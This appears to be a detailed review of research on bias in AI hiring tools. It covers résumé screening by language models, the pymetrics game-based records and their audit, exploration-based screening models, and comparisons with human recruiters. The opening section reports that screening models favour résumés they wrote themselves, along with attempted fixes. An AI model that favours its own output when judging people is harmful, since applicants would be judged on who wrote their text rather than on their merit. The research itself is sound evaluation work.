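In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

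This bias would disadvantage an underrepresented group if its members used AI less, perhaps because they couldn't afford the better models or didn't know that employers use them. Xu and colleagues did not measure who uses AI. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B use AI to write their résumés, and that doing so raises the chance of passing by 60%. The impact ratio for B would be 1.24/1.36, or 0.91. Even this large difference in AI use would produce a much smaller gap between the groups than between users and non-users. The bias could also favor an underrepresented group if its members who write in a second language used AI more.

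### Testing attempted fixes

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce a screening model's preference for résumés it wrote itself. In one, they instructed the model to ignore who wrote the résumé and consider only its substance. In the other, they took a majority vote among the screening model and smaller models that are worse at recognizing their own writing. These fixes reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. Even a 63% reduction would bring a bias of 82% down to about 30%, and the model would still pick its own version 65% of the time.

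A common fix for models trained on past hiring decisions is to resample the training data so that each group has the same rate of positive labels. This should make the model less likely to associate group membership with rejection. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) found that resampling appeared to work under standard measures but left a gap of about 10 percentage points.

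Sariola and colleagues used data from an earlier correspondence test of age discrimination, in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to employers hiring for retail, administrative, cleaning and security jobs. Applicants aged about 30 got callbacks 19% of the time, compared with 14% for those aged about 50 or 65. Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict these callbacks, as an employer might to automate screening. They measured fairness by the false positive rate, the share of applicants the model passed among those who should not have received a callback. A higher rate for younger applicants means that the model errs in their favor more often.

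The standard way to calculate this rate uses employers' actual decisions as the labels, and biased labels can hide the model's bias. In an example from the paper, each age group has 100 applicants without a callback, and the model passes 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones, a gap of 10 points. Now suppose 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, 20 of the 100 older applicants missed out only because of theirs, and the model passed 15 from each group of 20. With those labels corrected, the rates are 45 of 120 for the younger group and 5 of 80 for the older group, a gap of 31 points.

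An employer usually can't make this correction because it doesn't know how many past decisions were biased, or which ones. Researchers can work out how many from a correspondence test, because the younger and older applicants have comparable qualifications by design and fair employers would have called them back at equal rates. Sariola and colleagues therefore changed callback labels until the rates matched. To choose which labels to change, they estimated how much age had affected each applicant's outcome.

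Correcting the training data in the same way reduced the gap by up to 60% compared with resampling. But the researchers used the same technique to correct both the training labels and the test labels, so the test may not reveal whether the technique picks the wrong applicants. The technique also requires data from a correspondence test, which few employers have.

Sariola and colleagues also made the data more like an employer's own records, where nothing ensures that applicants from different groups are equally qualified. The standard measure could then show the wrong direction of bias. A model that seemed to discriminate against younger applicants actually discriminated against older ones, so an employer that tried to correct the apparent bias would have made the real bias worse.

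## Records of deployed screening tools

Records from a screening tool in use show what happened to real applicants, whereas experiments test how a model responds to applications that researchers invented or edited. In the largest study of such records, Bommasani and colleagues obtained the vendor pymetrics' records for December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion, and the jobs ranged from warehouse work to financial analysis.

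The company shared its data voluntarily. Under the agreement it could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not block publication.

### From a game to a recommendation

Applicants to pymetrics's clients played 12 or 16 of its games. One game, which involves popping balloons, measures tolerance for risk, according to Smith's interview with the researchers (*Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, 2026). The software recorded many features of how each person played.

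To build a model for a job, pymetrics had at least 50 of the client's current employees in that position play the same games. The model learned to distinguish their play from that of random people in pymetrics's database. The training label was therefore whether a person was one of the employees the client had picked, and the client influenced the model mainly through that choice.

The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5.

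Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, more than recruiters could have reviewed. The assumption is reasonable, but the records don't show what employers did next. Some employers received the results in three colors or five bands instead of two categories, and may have considered applicants just below the cutoff.

### One pass rate or hundreds

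Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants relative to white ones is 0.90, above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold.

US guidelines assess hiring procedures job by job, so the researchers tested for adverse impact separately for each position with enough applicants who had reported their race.

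| Group | Positions analyzed | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The widely quoted 10.6% is a share of 772 positions, not of all 1,746. Counted as people rather than applications, 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group.

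A pooled figure can hide such positions. Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs, and groups A and B send equal numbers of applications to each.

| | A: passed / applied | B: passed / applied | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 60 / 100 (60%) | 36 / 100 (36%) | 0.60 |
| Customer-service job | 180 / 300 (60%) | 180 / 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 240 / 400 (60%) | 216 / 400 (54%) | 0.90 |

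The finance model shows clear adverse impact (z = 3.4), but the pooled ratio is 0.90 because three-quarters of group B's applications were for customer service, where there was no gap. Equal treatment in customer service does not help people from group B who wanted to work in finance.

Stanford HAI gives a different example of the problem, in which a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, and the two patterns cancel out. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith that they found roughly this. The published figures fit the two-job example better, because if large gaps in opposite directions were canceling out, many positions would show adverse impact against white applicants, and only four did.

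The gaps at the 82 positions were also large. If the models had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most-selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have passed, an average shortfall of 29 percentage points. Spread over all applications from Black applicants, the shortfall is 7.4 points. This is more than the pooled gap of 5.8 points between Black and white applicants, so a minority of positions could account for the whole gap. For Asian applicants, the shortfall at the 47 positions was 29,320 applications, or 25 points.

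Adverse impact against Black applicants was most common in professional jobs. It appeared in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions and 16 of 115 business and finance positions, but only 2 of 64 sales positions. This pattern is tentative because more than half of the positions had no occupation code.

Adverse impact by sex was much rarer. Of the positions analyzed, 1.75% showed it against women and 0.1% against men. When the researchers split the groups by both race and sex, 51% of Black women had applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black women. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 30.7% for all Black applicants, because each group's pass rate is compared with the highest group's, and the highest rate among many small groups tends to be higher than the highest among a few large ones.

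### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Testing many positions produces false alarms. If a screen treated two groups identically at 1,000 positions, tests at the usual 5% level would still show a significant difference at about 50 of them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to an average of at most 5% of the significant results.

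The method starts with each position's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. It ranks the m positions from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

p(k) ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

where k is the position's rank. That position and all those ranked before it count as significant. Suppose ten positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030, 0.045 and five values above 0.05. Without a correction, five are significant. With it, the third passes because 0.012 is below 0.015, but the fourth would have to be 0.020 or less and the fifth 0.025 or less. The last five miss their limits too, so only three remain.

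In the pymetrics data, the correction lowered the count of positions with adverse impact from 136 to 82 for Black applicants and from 75 to 47 for Asian applicants. The researchers note that the uncorrected counts may matter just as much legally, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single position.

The correction doesn't remove every source of false alarms. The researchers compared each group with the group that had the highest pass rate at that position, and the highest of several rates is often partly due to luck. This problem is worse for small groups, whose pass rates vary more. But only six positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants, who were slightly fewer than Black applicants and so should have been about as exposed to the problem. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 82.

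### The vendor's own figures

The company's researchers had earlier published an analysis of about 400,000 real candidates for 60 jobs at 26 employers. It found no differences between groups large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. The impact ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants averaged 0.93.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to, because the vendor's average ratio of 0.93 doesn't show that every job was above the 0.8 threshold. The ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10 across jobs. If they followed a bell curve, about one job in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8, close to the share that Bommasani and colleagues found. Some of that spread would be due to chance, and a low ratio alone does not meet their definition of adverse impact.

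Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the new study. Harver does not appear to have published a reply elsewhere.

### An audit that the vendor paid for

Pymetrics had long said that it removed bias from every model before using it. In the summer of 2020, it paid four computer scientists at Northeastern University to check. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that the company did what it described. The company paid the university in full, as a grant, before the auditors delivered their findings. The payment did not depend on the result, and the auditors kept the right to publish.

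The auditors examined the source code and found that the models never used race or sex as an input. The software used this information only afterwards, to test whether a finished model met the four-fifths rule. The auditors also tried to make the software produce a model that would fail this test by giving it fabricated training data, such as a set of successful employees in which white men were heavily overrepresented. The software either produced no model or produced one that passed. Before releasing a model, a data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a colleague then reviewed.

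A model that passed all these checks could still show adverse impact in use, because the people pymetrics tested it on may differ from the applicants for a particular job. Wilson and colleagues explain that the test group was a random sample of people who had played the games and answered a demographic survey. An investment bank's Black applicants, for example, may play differently from Black players in general, and its white applicants may play differently from white players in general. If a model had a ratio of 0.82 in the test group, even a slight difference could bring it below 0.8 among real applicants.

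The cutoff also matters. When the auditors retested one model at different cutoffs, it met the four-fifths rule up to the 80th percentile, but they did not report that it did so at stricter ones. An employer that took only the top tenth of candidates could not rely on a test at the company's usual cutoffs, the 50th and 70th percentiles.

The company rechecked its models after real applicants had used them, but the audit did not cover those checks. The auditors also agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule as a standard or examine combinations of race and sex, and they did not assess whether the games predict job performance. Their finding that the company followed its procedure is credible, but it does not establish what happened to applicants.

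The auditors compared how groups scored on 64 traits from the games. Between 18% and 33% of the comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference, depending on the statistical test. These differences may help explain how a game can disadvantage a racial group. Bana guesses that some of the behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race, and mentions a friend's observation that avoiding risk looks different for someone at the poverty line. She also notes that the models learn from each company's current staff, who may not be very diverse. She stresses that the study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

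Differences in how groups play do not always lead to different pass rates. Between 30% and 47% of the comparisons between men and women showed significant differences, yet adverse impact by sex was rare. The pre-release test may have worked better for sex than for race, or the traits that differ between men and women may have had less weight in the models.

### Who was qualified

In the pymetrics records, pass rates were unequal at some positions. The records can't show whether the models rejected qualified Black or Asian applicants more often than equally qualified white ones, because Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability. Any of the three cases in the earlier example of 1,000 applicants could produce the gaps they found.

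The audit gives the best hint that the models rejected capable people. In the one model that Wilson and colleagues examined closely, recall was 0.75, which means that it identified about three-quarters of the employees whom the client had chosen as examples of success and missed the rest, who were already doing the job. The auditors did not break this figure down by race, and one model is weak evidence about the hundreds of others. But recall is much closer to a false rejection rate than an impact ratio is, and vendors could calculate it by group whenever enough of a client's employees agree to report their race.

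Bana advises employers to fill this gap by letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage to see how they fare.

Race is also missing for about 60% of the applicants, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask about it. The researchers had to leave out positions with too few answers, so they expect that they undercounted adverse impact. They probably did undercount the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if employers that allowed the question hired differently from those that didn't.

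Many of the applicants were outside the United States. Only 16% listed the US as their country, 7% listed India, and more than half listed none. Where a position drew applicants from several countries, a gap between Asian and white applicants may partly reflect differences in language or schooling. Some positions may also fall outside American employment law. Bana makes this point about the vendor's earlier analysis, and it applies equally to the new one.

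The results don't carry over directly to résumé screening. A game contains no names, colleges or career gaps, so the most familiar proxies were absent. Racial gaps still appeared, which is a reason to test other tools position by position, but the results can't be used to estimate how large the gaps in those tools would be.

### Rejection by every employer

An applicant rejected by one employer may not get an independent assessment from another if both use the same vendor. The vendor stored each person's gameplay and reused it for 330 days, so several employers could judge an applicant on the same set of games. In 42 cases, employers shared the same model, which gave an applicant the same score at each of them.

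Bommasani and colleagues measured systemic rejection as the share of applicants whom the models did not recommend for any position they applied to. To judge whether that share was high, they calculated what it would be if the decisions for different positions were independent. An applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere would then be the product of the positions' rejection rates. For example, someone who applies to three positions with rejection rates of 40%, 50% and 30% would have a 6% chance of being rejected for all three (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3).

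Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position rejected half its applicants, which is more than the average, and the decisions were independent, about 6% would get none. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none, compared with 0.1% under the same assumptions. Using the positions' actual rejection rates, the researchers found significantly more systemic rejection than independent decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications.

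The 4% figure, which has attracted the most attention, comes from the 522 applicants who applied to exactly ten positions, only about 20 of whom were rejected from all ten. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to only one position, so they could not have been rejected from several.

The excess of repeated failures arises because some people do consistently worse than others. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80% chance of passing each screen and the other half have a 20% chance. The average pass rate is 50%, but 5.4% of applicants would fail ten screens in a row, more than 50 times the share if everyone had a 50% chance.

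How to interpret this depends on why those people do worse. If they play the games in an unusual way unrelated to their work, the vendor is causing many employers to reject capable applicants. If they lack skills that all the jobs require, even perfect screens would reject them everywhere. Independence is therefore a useful statistical benchmark but not a standard of fairness, and good screens for similar jobs would often violate it.

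The researchers compared this result with data from the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. When they treated résumés with the same name and group signals as one applicant, they found about as much systemic rejection as would be expected if employers decided independently. They suggest that the excess in the vendor's records may be specific to settings where one vendor assesses everyone.

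This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, which left few lasting differences in quality for employers to agree about. Real applicants differ a great deal, so employers with separate recruiters would probably agree on many of them too. A better comparison would follow real applicants across employers that use different vendors, but no one seems to have that data.

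### Would more applications help?

Because the models always produce the same result for the same gameplay, the researchers could also examine what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. No applicant was rejected by every model, and the fewest recommendations anyone received was 52.

Because nobody applies to 495 jobs, the researchers also ran a more realistic version. For each applicant, they took the models that had assessed that person and added every model that shared at least one applicant with those. They then drew at random from this pool, which averaged 145 models per person. The share of applicants with no recommendation first fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

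The figure of 25 depends on a few applicants who passed very rarely, because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person. It does not mean that a typical applicant needs 25 attempts. Someone with the lowest pass rate in the simulation, 52 models out of 495, would have about a 6% chance of failing all 25 models drawn at random from the full set. Passing a model also only means that the applicant is recommended to a recruiter.

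Bommasani and colleagues do not report rates of systemic rejection by race, but repeated applications can magnify a modest gap. At the pooled pass rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, and assuming independent decisions, 5.1% of Black applicants and 3.0% of white applicants who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.90, but Black applicants would be 1.7 times as likely as white applicants to be rejected from all four positions.

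### A résumé tool compared with language models

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) presents records from a deployed résumé screener. All four researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a matching model called Match Score, and they compared it with nine language models. They used about 10,000 pairs of real candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, with names and other personal details removed from the résumés. They counted candidates as successful if they reached an on-site interview, received an offer or were hired.

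Anzenberg and colleagues found that Match Score predicted success better than the language models did, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.74 to 0.77. When they passed everyone at or above each model's median score, the lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957 for Match Score and between 0.640 and 0.809 for the language models. They conclude that employers should not use general-purpose models for hiring without extensive safeguards, and that a purpose-built model can be more accurate and fairer.

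The accuracy result is less impressive than it seems because Match Score was trained on hiring data, while the language models received only a prompt. This gave Match Score an advantage at predicting what recruiters do. If recruiters could see the score when deciding whom to interview, it would also have influenced the outcomes it predicted. "Successful" here means that an employer liked the candidate, not that the candidate did the job well.

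GPT-4o passed 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of white candidates, 65.9% of Black candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates. Its lowest impact ratio, 0.774, compares Native American candidates with Asian candidates. The ratio for Black candidates compared with white candidates was 0.96. Llama 4 Maverick also passed Asian candidates most often, and its ratio for Black candidates compared with white candidates was 0.94. In the pymetrics data, however, Asian applicants were among those who did worst, so these records do not show one consistent racial pattern across screening tools.

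Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the gaps to bias in the language models. But unlike the résumés in a correspondence test, these came from real people with different experience and education, so some of the gaps could reflect differences in qualifications. Such differences could also have affected Match Score's nearly equal pass rates.

All these ratios pool candidates across jobs, as the early pymetrics figures did. A sample of 10,000 pairs spread over many industries and roles is probably too small to check most positions separately, but Eightfold's full records might be large enough. The published comparison gives only the share of each group that passed, but Eightfold also has an outcome for each candidate, which the pymetrics researchers lacked. The company could use these outcomes to report how often each model rejected successful candidates from each group. This would test equal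 opportunity, using employers' decisions as a proxy for qualification.

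## Algorithms compared with human recruiters on the same applicants

A screening model with unequal pass rates can still be an improvement if the recruiters it replaces were worse. Experiments with altered names have found human bias in many countries. Recruiters also work fast, spending a median of 31 seconds on each résumé in one study cited in *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025). The pymetrics records can't show whether recruiters would have treated the rejected applicants any better. To find out, people and software would have to judge the same applicants, and there would have to be a way to tell which judgments were right.

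### The missing outcomes

If a model picks someone whom recruiters rejected, nobody knows how the interview would have gone. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Looking only at interviewed applicants doesn't solve it, because recruiters may have already rejected weak applicants whom the model would have let through.

One way around the problem is to reweight the interviewed applicants so that they stand in for similar people who never got an interview. Suppose 500 applicants have business degrees and 500 have science degrees. Recruiters interview 80 from business, of whom the firm hires 8, and 20 from science, of whom it hires 6, so the hire rate is 14%. A model would have interviewed 20 from business and 80 from science. To estimate its hire rate, count each business interviewee as a quarter of a person (20/80) and each science interviewee as four people (80/20):

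estimated hire rate = (0.25 × 8 + 4 × 6) / 100 = 26%

This estimate assumes that the 20 science graduates recruiters chose were typical of those the model would choose. If recruiters picked the best 20 by noticing something the data don't record, the estimate is too high.

Researchers can use the random assignment of applications to recruiters as a check. Suppose a strict recruiter interviews 40 of 1,000 applicants, and a lenient one interviews 60 of another 1,000. If recruiters can recognize ability, the lenient one's extra 20 interviewees should be weaker, which would lower the hire rate. If the firm instead hires 4 of the 40 and 6 of the 60, the extra 20 were hired at the same rate as the others. Researchers can also check whether borderline applicants whom a model scored high did better than those it scored low. This method works even if the data omit some of what recruiters saw, but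 it applies only to applicants whose interview depended on which recruiter they got.

### Two models at one firm

Li and colleagues used both methods on 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company from January 2016 to April 2019. The company's recruiters never met the applicants and rejected 95% of them based on the online application. About 90% of the interviews they granted didn't lead to a hire.

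The researchers built two screening models and tested them on the applications from 2018 and 2019. The first is a standard predictive model, which works as follows:

1. It starts with the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The training label is whether the firm made an offer that the person accepted.
2. It fits a regression that predicts this label from education, work history, race, sex and other details, and drops the details that help little.
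3. It scores new applicants and picks the highest scorers, as many as recruiters really interviewed that month.
4. After every 100 applicants, it adds the outcomes of its picks to the training data and fits the regression again.

Training was deliberately limited to applicants who had interviews. Some vendors instead label everyone recruiters rejected as a failure, which assumes the recruiters judged those applicants correctly.

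The second model makes the same prediction but adds a bonus for uncertainty. It belongs to a family of methods called contextual bandits, which balance choosing the option that looks best now against trying less familiar ones to learn from the result. An applicant's score is:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

where B is larger for applicants who differ more from the people in the training data. If the model used only one yes-or-no feature, the formula for B would be:

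B = |x − x̄| / √Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

Here x is 1 if the applicant has the feature and 0 if not, x̄ is the average of x, and the sum covers everyone in the training data. The full formula does the same for many features at once and accounts for correlations between them.

Suppose the training data contain 2,500 people, of whom 100 have a theater degree, so x̄ is 0.04 and the square root is 9.8. The firm hired 20% of the others but only 12% of the theater graduates. Two people now apply:

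| | Predicted chance | Bonus (1.96 × B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics graduate | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Theater graduate | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The standard model picks the economist and gets no new data on theater graduates. The exploration model picks the theater graduate. If the firm interviews 300 more of them and again hires 12%, their bonus falls to 0.09 and their score to 0.211, just below the economists' 0.215. If the firm hires 25% of the 300 instead, the predicted chance for theater graduates rises to 22%, and the standard model would pick them too. Without data from those interviews, its prediction would have stayed the same.

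### Who got interviews and who got jobs

The two models made similar gains in hire rates but had opposite effects on the number of Black and Hispanic interviewees.

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploration model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those selected who are hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

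Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 13% of the pool. Recruiters selected them at about 0.69 times the rate of other applicants, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The standard model would have lowered that ratio to 0.29. The exploration model would have selected them at more than twice the rate of other applicants, which also departs from demographic parity, but in their favor.

Fewer interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants don't necessarily mean fewer jobs for them. Suppose that, under each selection method, the firm hired Black and Hispanic interviewees at the same rate as other interviewees. Out of 1,000 interviews, the recruiters' choices would lead to about 9 Black and Hispanic hires (94 × 10%), the standard model's to 13 and the exploration model's to 66. The recruiters' figure is probably too high, because Black and Hispanic applicants accounted for less than 5%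 of the firm's hires. The models' figures could also be too high. But a model that picks better candidates within each group could reject fewer qualified Black and Hispanic applicants than recruiters do, even if it selects fewer of them for interviews.

The hire rates for the standard and exploration models are reweighted estimates, since many of the people they selected never had an interview. The other checks support them. Li and colleagues compared the standard model with one trained to imitate the recruiters, using only applicants who had interviews. Where the two disagreed, the firm had hired 17% to 20% of the applicants the standard model rated more highly and 5% to 8% of those the imitation model rated more highly. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters weren't spotting ability that was absent from the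 data. Borderline applicants with high scores from either the standard or the exploration model were more likely to be hired than those with low scores. High scorers on the exploration model were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while high scorers on the standard model were less likely to be.

This was a simulation on old records, so the models could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had also interviewed. If the exploration model selected 50 theater graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from only those five. Its uncertainty therefore fell more slowly than it would in real use, which may have kept the bonuses high. Li and colleagues saw no decline in the Black and Hispanic share over the 16 months, but a model in real use could behave differently.

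### Hiding race and sex

Both models used race and sex as inputs, which would expose an American employer to claims of unequal treatment. Li and colleagues therefore reran the exploration model without those inputs. The Black and Hispanic share of those selected fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 10% and close to the Black and Hispanic share of applicants. The hire rate fell slightly.

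When race was hidden from the model, the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, and the white share fell from 33% to 23%. Most applicants were Asian, so when the model had data on race, being Asian made an applicant more typical and lowered the bonus. Without that data, the same applicants stood out for their less common education and work histories. The bonus rewards traits that are rare in the data, which may not include membership in an underrepresented group.

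The researchers also tried adding a quota to the standard model, so that its selections matched the racial mix of the applicant pool. Its estimated hire rate fell from 32% to about 10%. The change in racial mix can't explain most of that drop. The quota would have moved only about one interview in eight to a different racial group, so even if the firm had hired everyone who lost a place and no one who gained one, the rate would have stayed near 20%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to applying the quota to every batch of 100 applicants, which forced the model to take about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, however strong or weak that batch was. A quota applied over a longer period might lower the hire rate much less.

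### Being hired as a measure of quality

In this study, "qualified" means the firm would hire the person after an interview. That is a better measure than a recruiter's opinion of a résumé, but the models can still learn any bias the interviewers have. Exploration doesn't correct that bias. If interviewers underrated Black candidates, the exploration model would select more Black applicants at first, then fewer as interviewers rejected them.

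The label also counts people who turned down an offer as failures. When Li and colleagues trained the models to predict offers instead, the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants fell below 2% under the standard model and was about 15% under the exploration model. Applicants selected by either model still received offers at a higher rate than those selected by the recruiters.

Evidence on later performance is thin, with job ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period. Among workers with performance data, those whom recruiters had been most likely to interview tended to have slightly worse ratings and promotion records. Higher scores from the exploration model were associated with better performance on some measures. The standard model's scores were also positively associated with performance, but the relationship was not statistically significant.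 These results don't support the idea that recruiters were passing over applicants who were likely to be hired in order to find better workers. But everyone with a rating had already passed the firm's interviews, so the data can't show whether those interviews were fair.

### Overriding recruiters at random

An experiment can fill in the missing outcomes by interviewing people whom recruiters would have rejected. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes one at a large company hiring software engineers. A model scored about 40,000 applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of a job offer. A random half of the 800 automatically got an interview, and the rest went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

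Recruiters interviewed about half of the 800 applicants without the model's help. Automatic interviews raised that share by 30 percentage points, and most of the remaining applicants had withdrawn. Of the extra people interviewed, 37% got an offer. In a group of 400, that is about 120 people whom recruiters would have rejected, 44 of whom were good enough for an offer. The extra candidates were also more likely to accept their offers, and those who joined scored 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations higher on productivity, though Cowgill measured productivity by lines of code added and deleted.

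This is unusually direct evidence that human screeners reject qualified people, but it doesn't show that the model would have rejected fewer. The 800 accounted for only about 30% of the company's hires from this pool, so most hires had scored below the model's cutoff. An employer that used the model alone with that cutoff would have rejected them all. Cowgill chose the cutoff partly to limit the number of extra interviews, and a lower one would have excluded fewer of them.

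The model was trained on the company's past offers, and its designers did not correct for the bias of earlier recruiters. Cowgill attributes its success to the recruiters' inconsistency. Suppose 60% of applicants from lesser-known colleges would pass an interview, compared with 30% from elite ones. If recruiters interview 20% of the first group and 30% of the second, offers go to 12% and 9% of applicants, and a model trained on offers learns to prefer the lesser-known colleges. If recruiters interview only 5% of the first group, offers go to 3% and 9%, and the model learns the recruiters' preference for elite colleges instead. A model is therefore most likely to copy biases that recruiters apply consistently. Cowgill suggests that biases about race or sex may be too consistent for a model to unlearn, and shows that if interviewers are also biased enough, no amount of inconsistency among recruiters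 will help.

Cowgill reports that the model led to more hires of women, racial minorities and graduates of non-elite colleges. But the 2020 draft's section on differences between groups contains only a heading, so the size of those gains is unclear.

Cowgill's experiment also showed that a model's weights are a poor guide to whom it helps, because they often pointed in the opposite direction from the model's effects. A model can penalize inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters penalize it more. By the same reasoning, the penalty Amazon's tool gave the word "women's" is clear evidence of a flaw, but it can't show whether women would have done better with Amazon's recruiters.

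### Job tests and the managers who overrule them

Employers were replacing human judgment with test scores well before they used machine learning to screen résumés. Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a retailer whose 1,363 stores switched from informal screening to a job test over about a year. The test had no measurable effect on minority hiring, even though minority applicants scored lower on it. New hires' typical tenure rose by more than 10%, with similar gains for minority and other workers.

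The test would leave minority hiring unchanged if managers' informal judgments had already rated minority applicants lower by about as much as the test did. The scores would then only help managers choose better within each group. Autor and Scarborough think the most plausible reason is that both the test and the managers were unbiased. But a test and managers with the same bias could also produce this result. The safer conclusion is that the test was no worse for minority applicants than the screening it replaced.

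Many employers leave the final decision to a person, who can hire a good applicant despite a bad score. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) tested how well this works at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs. A test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore the rating. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

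Managers who made more exceptions tended to hire workers who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with about 6% less time in the job, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. Hoffman and colleagues also found that, among applicants whom managers first passed over and then hired in a later month, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The gap between greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4% and could have been chance.

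The researchers couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where green applicants turned down an offer. The pattern held when they looked only at pools with enough green applicants to fill every opening. Time in the job is also a narrow measure of quality, but data on output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, showed no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people. These results weaken the general case for letting managers overrule a test, though overrides could still help a particular group that the test underrates.

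### Interviews scored by software and by people

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison by race and sex. The researchers advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and had 1,019 completed recorded interviews scored by both a widely used commercial AI tool and professional recruiters, using the same criteria. The tool received only a transcript, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recording.

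The tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men. The recruiters scored women 0.11 lower, though that difference could be due to chance. The tool scored minority applicants, most of them Black or Hispanic, 0.19 higher than white and Asian applicants, while the recruiters scored them 0.14 lower. The table shows how these differences would affect a shortlist of the top quarter.

| | All interviewed | Recruiters' shortlist | AI shortlist |
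|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Minority applicants | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

Avery and colleagues also report a larger gap for the top 10%, where men make up 42.2% of the AI's shortlist. That comparison is less reliable because so many of the recruiters' scores were tied that their "top 10%" contained about a quarter of the applicants.

The AI shortlist is more diverse than the recruiters' but no closer to the mix of people who were interviewed. On the recruiters' list, women's selection rate is about 0.85 times men's, which meets the four-fifths rule. On the AI list, men's rate is about 0.64 times women's, which does not. Whether the tool corrected a human bias or introduced a new one depends on who was better qualified, so the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later.

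The AI scores predicted applicants' later career outcomes somewhat better than the recruiters' scores did. Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores. When both scores were included in the same analysis, the recruiters' scores added almost no predictive power, although the difference between the two was only marginally significant. The AI scores were also better at predicting which unemployed applicants found work and who held a senior job.

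These differences are real but modest, since the AI score explained only about 2% of the variation in who got a new job. Finding a job also doesn't show that someone does it well. Many large employers use this tool, so some applicants may have found work because similar software rated their answers highly. The scores predicted who found a job about equally well for men and women, and for minority and other applicants. But that doesn't show that men and women with the same score were equally likely to find a job, which calibration would require.

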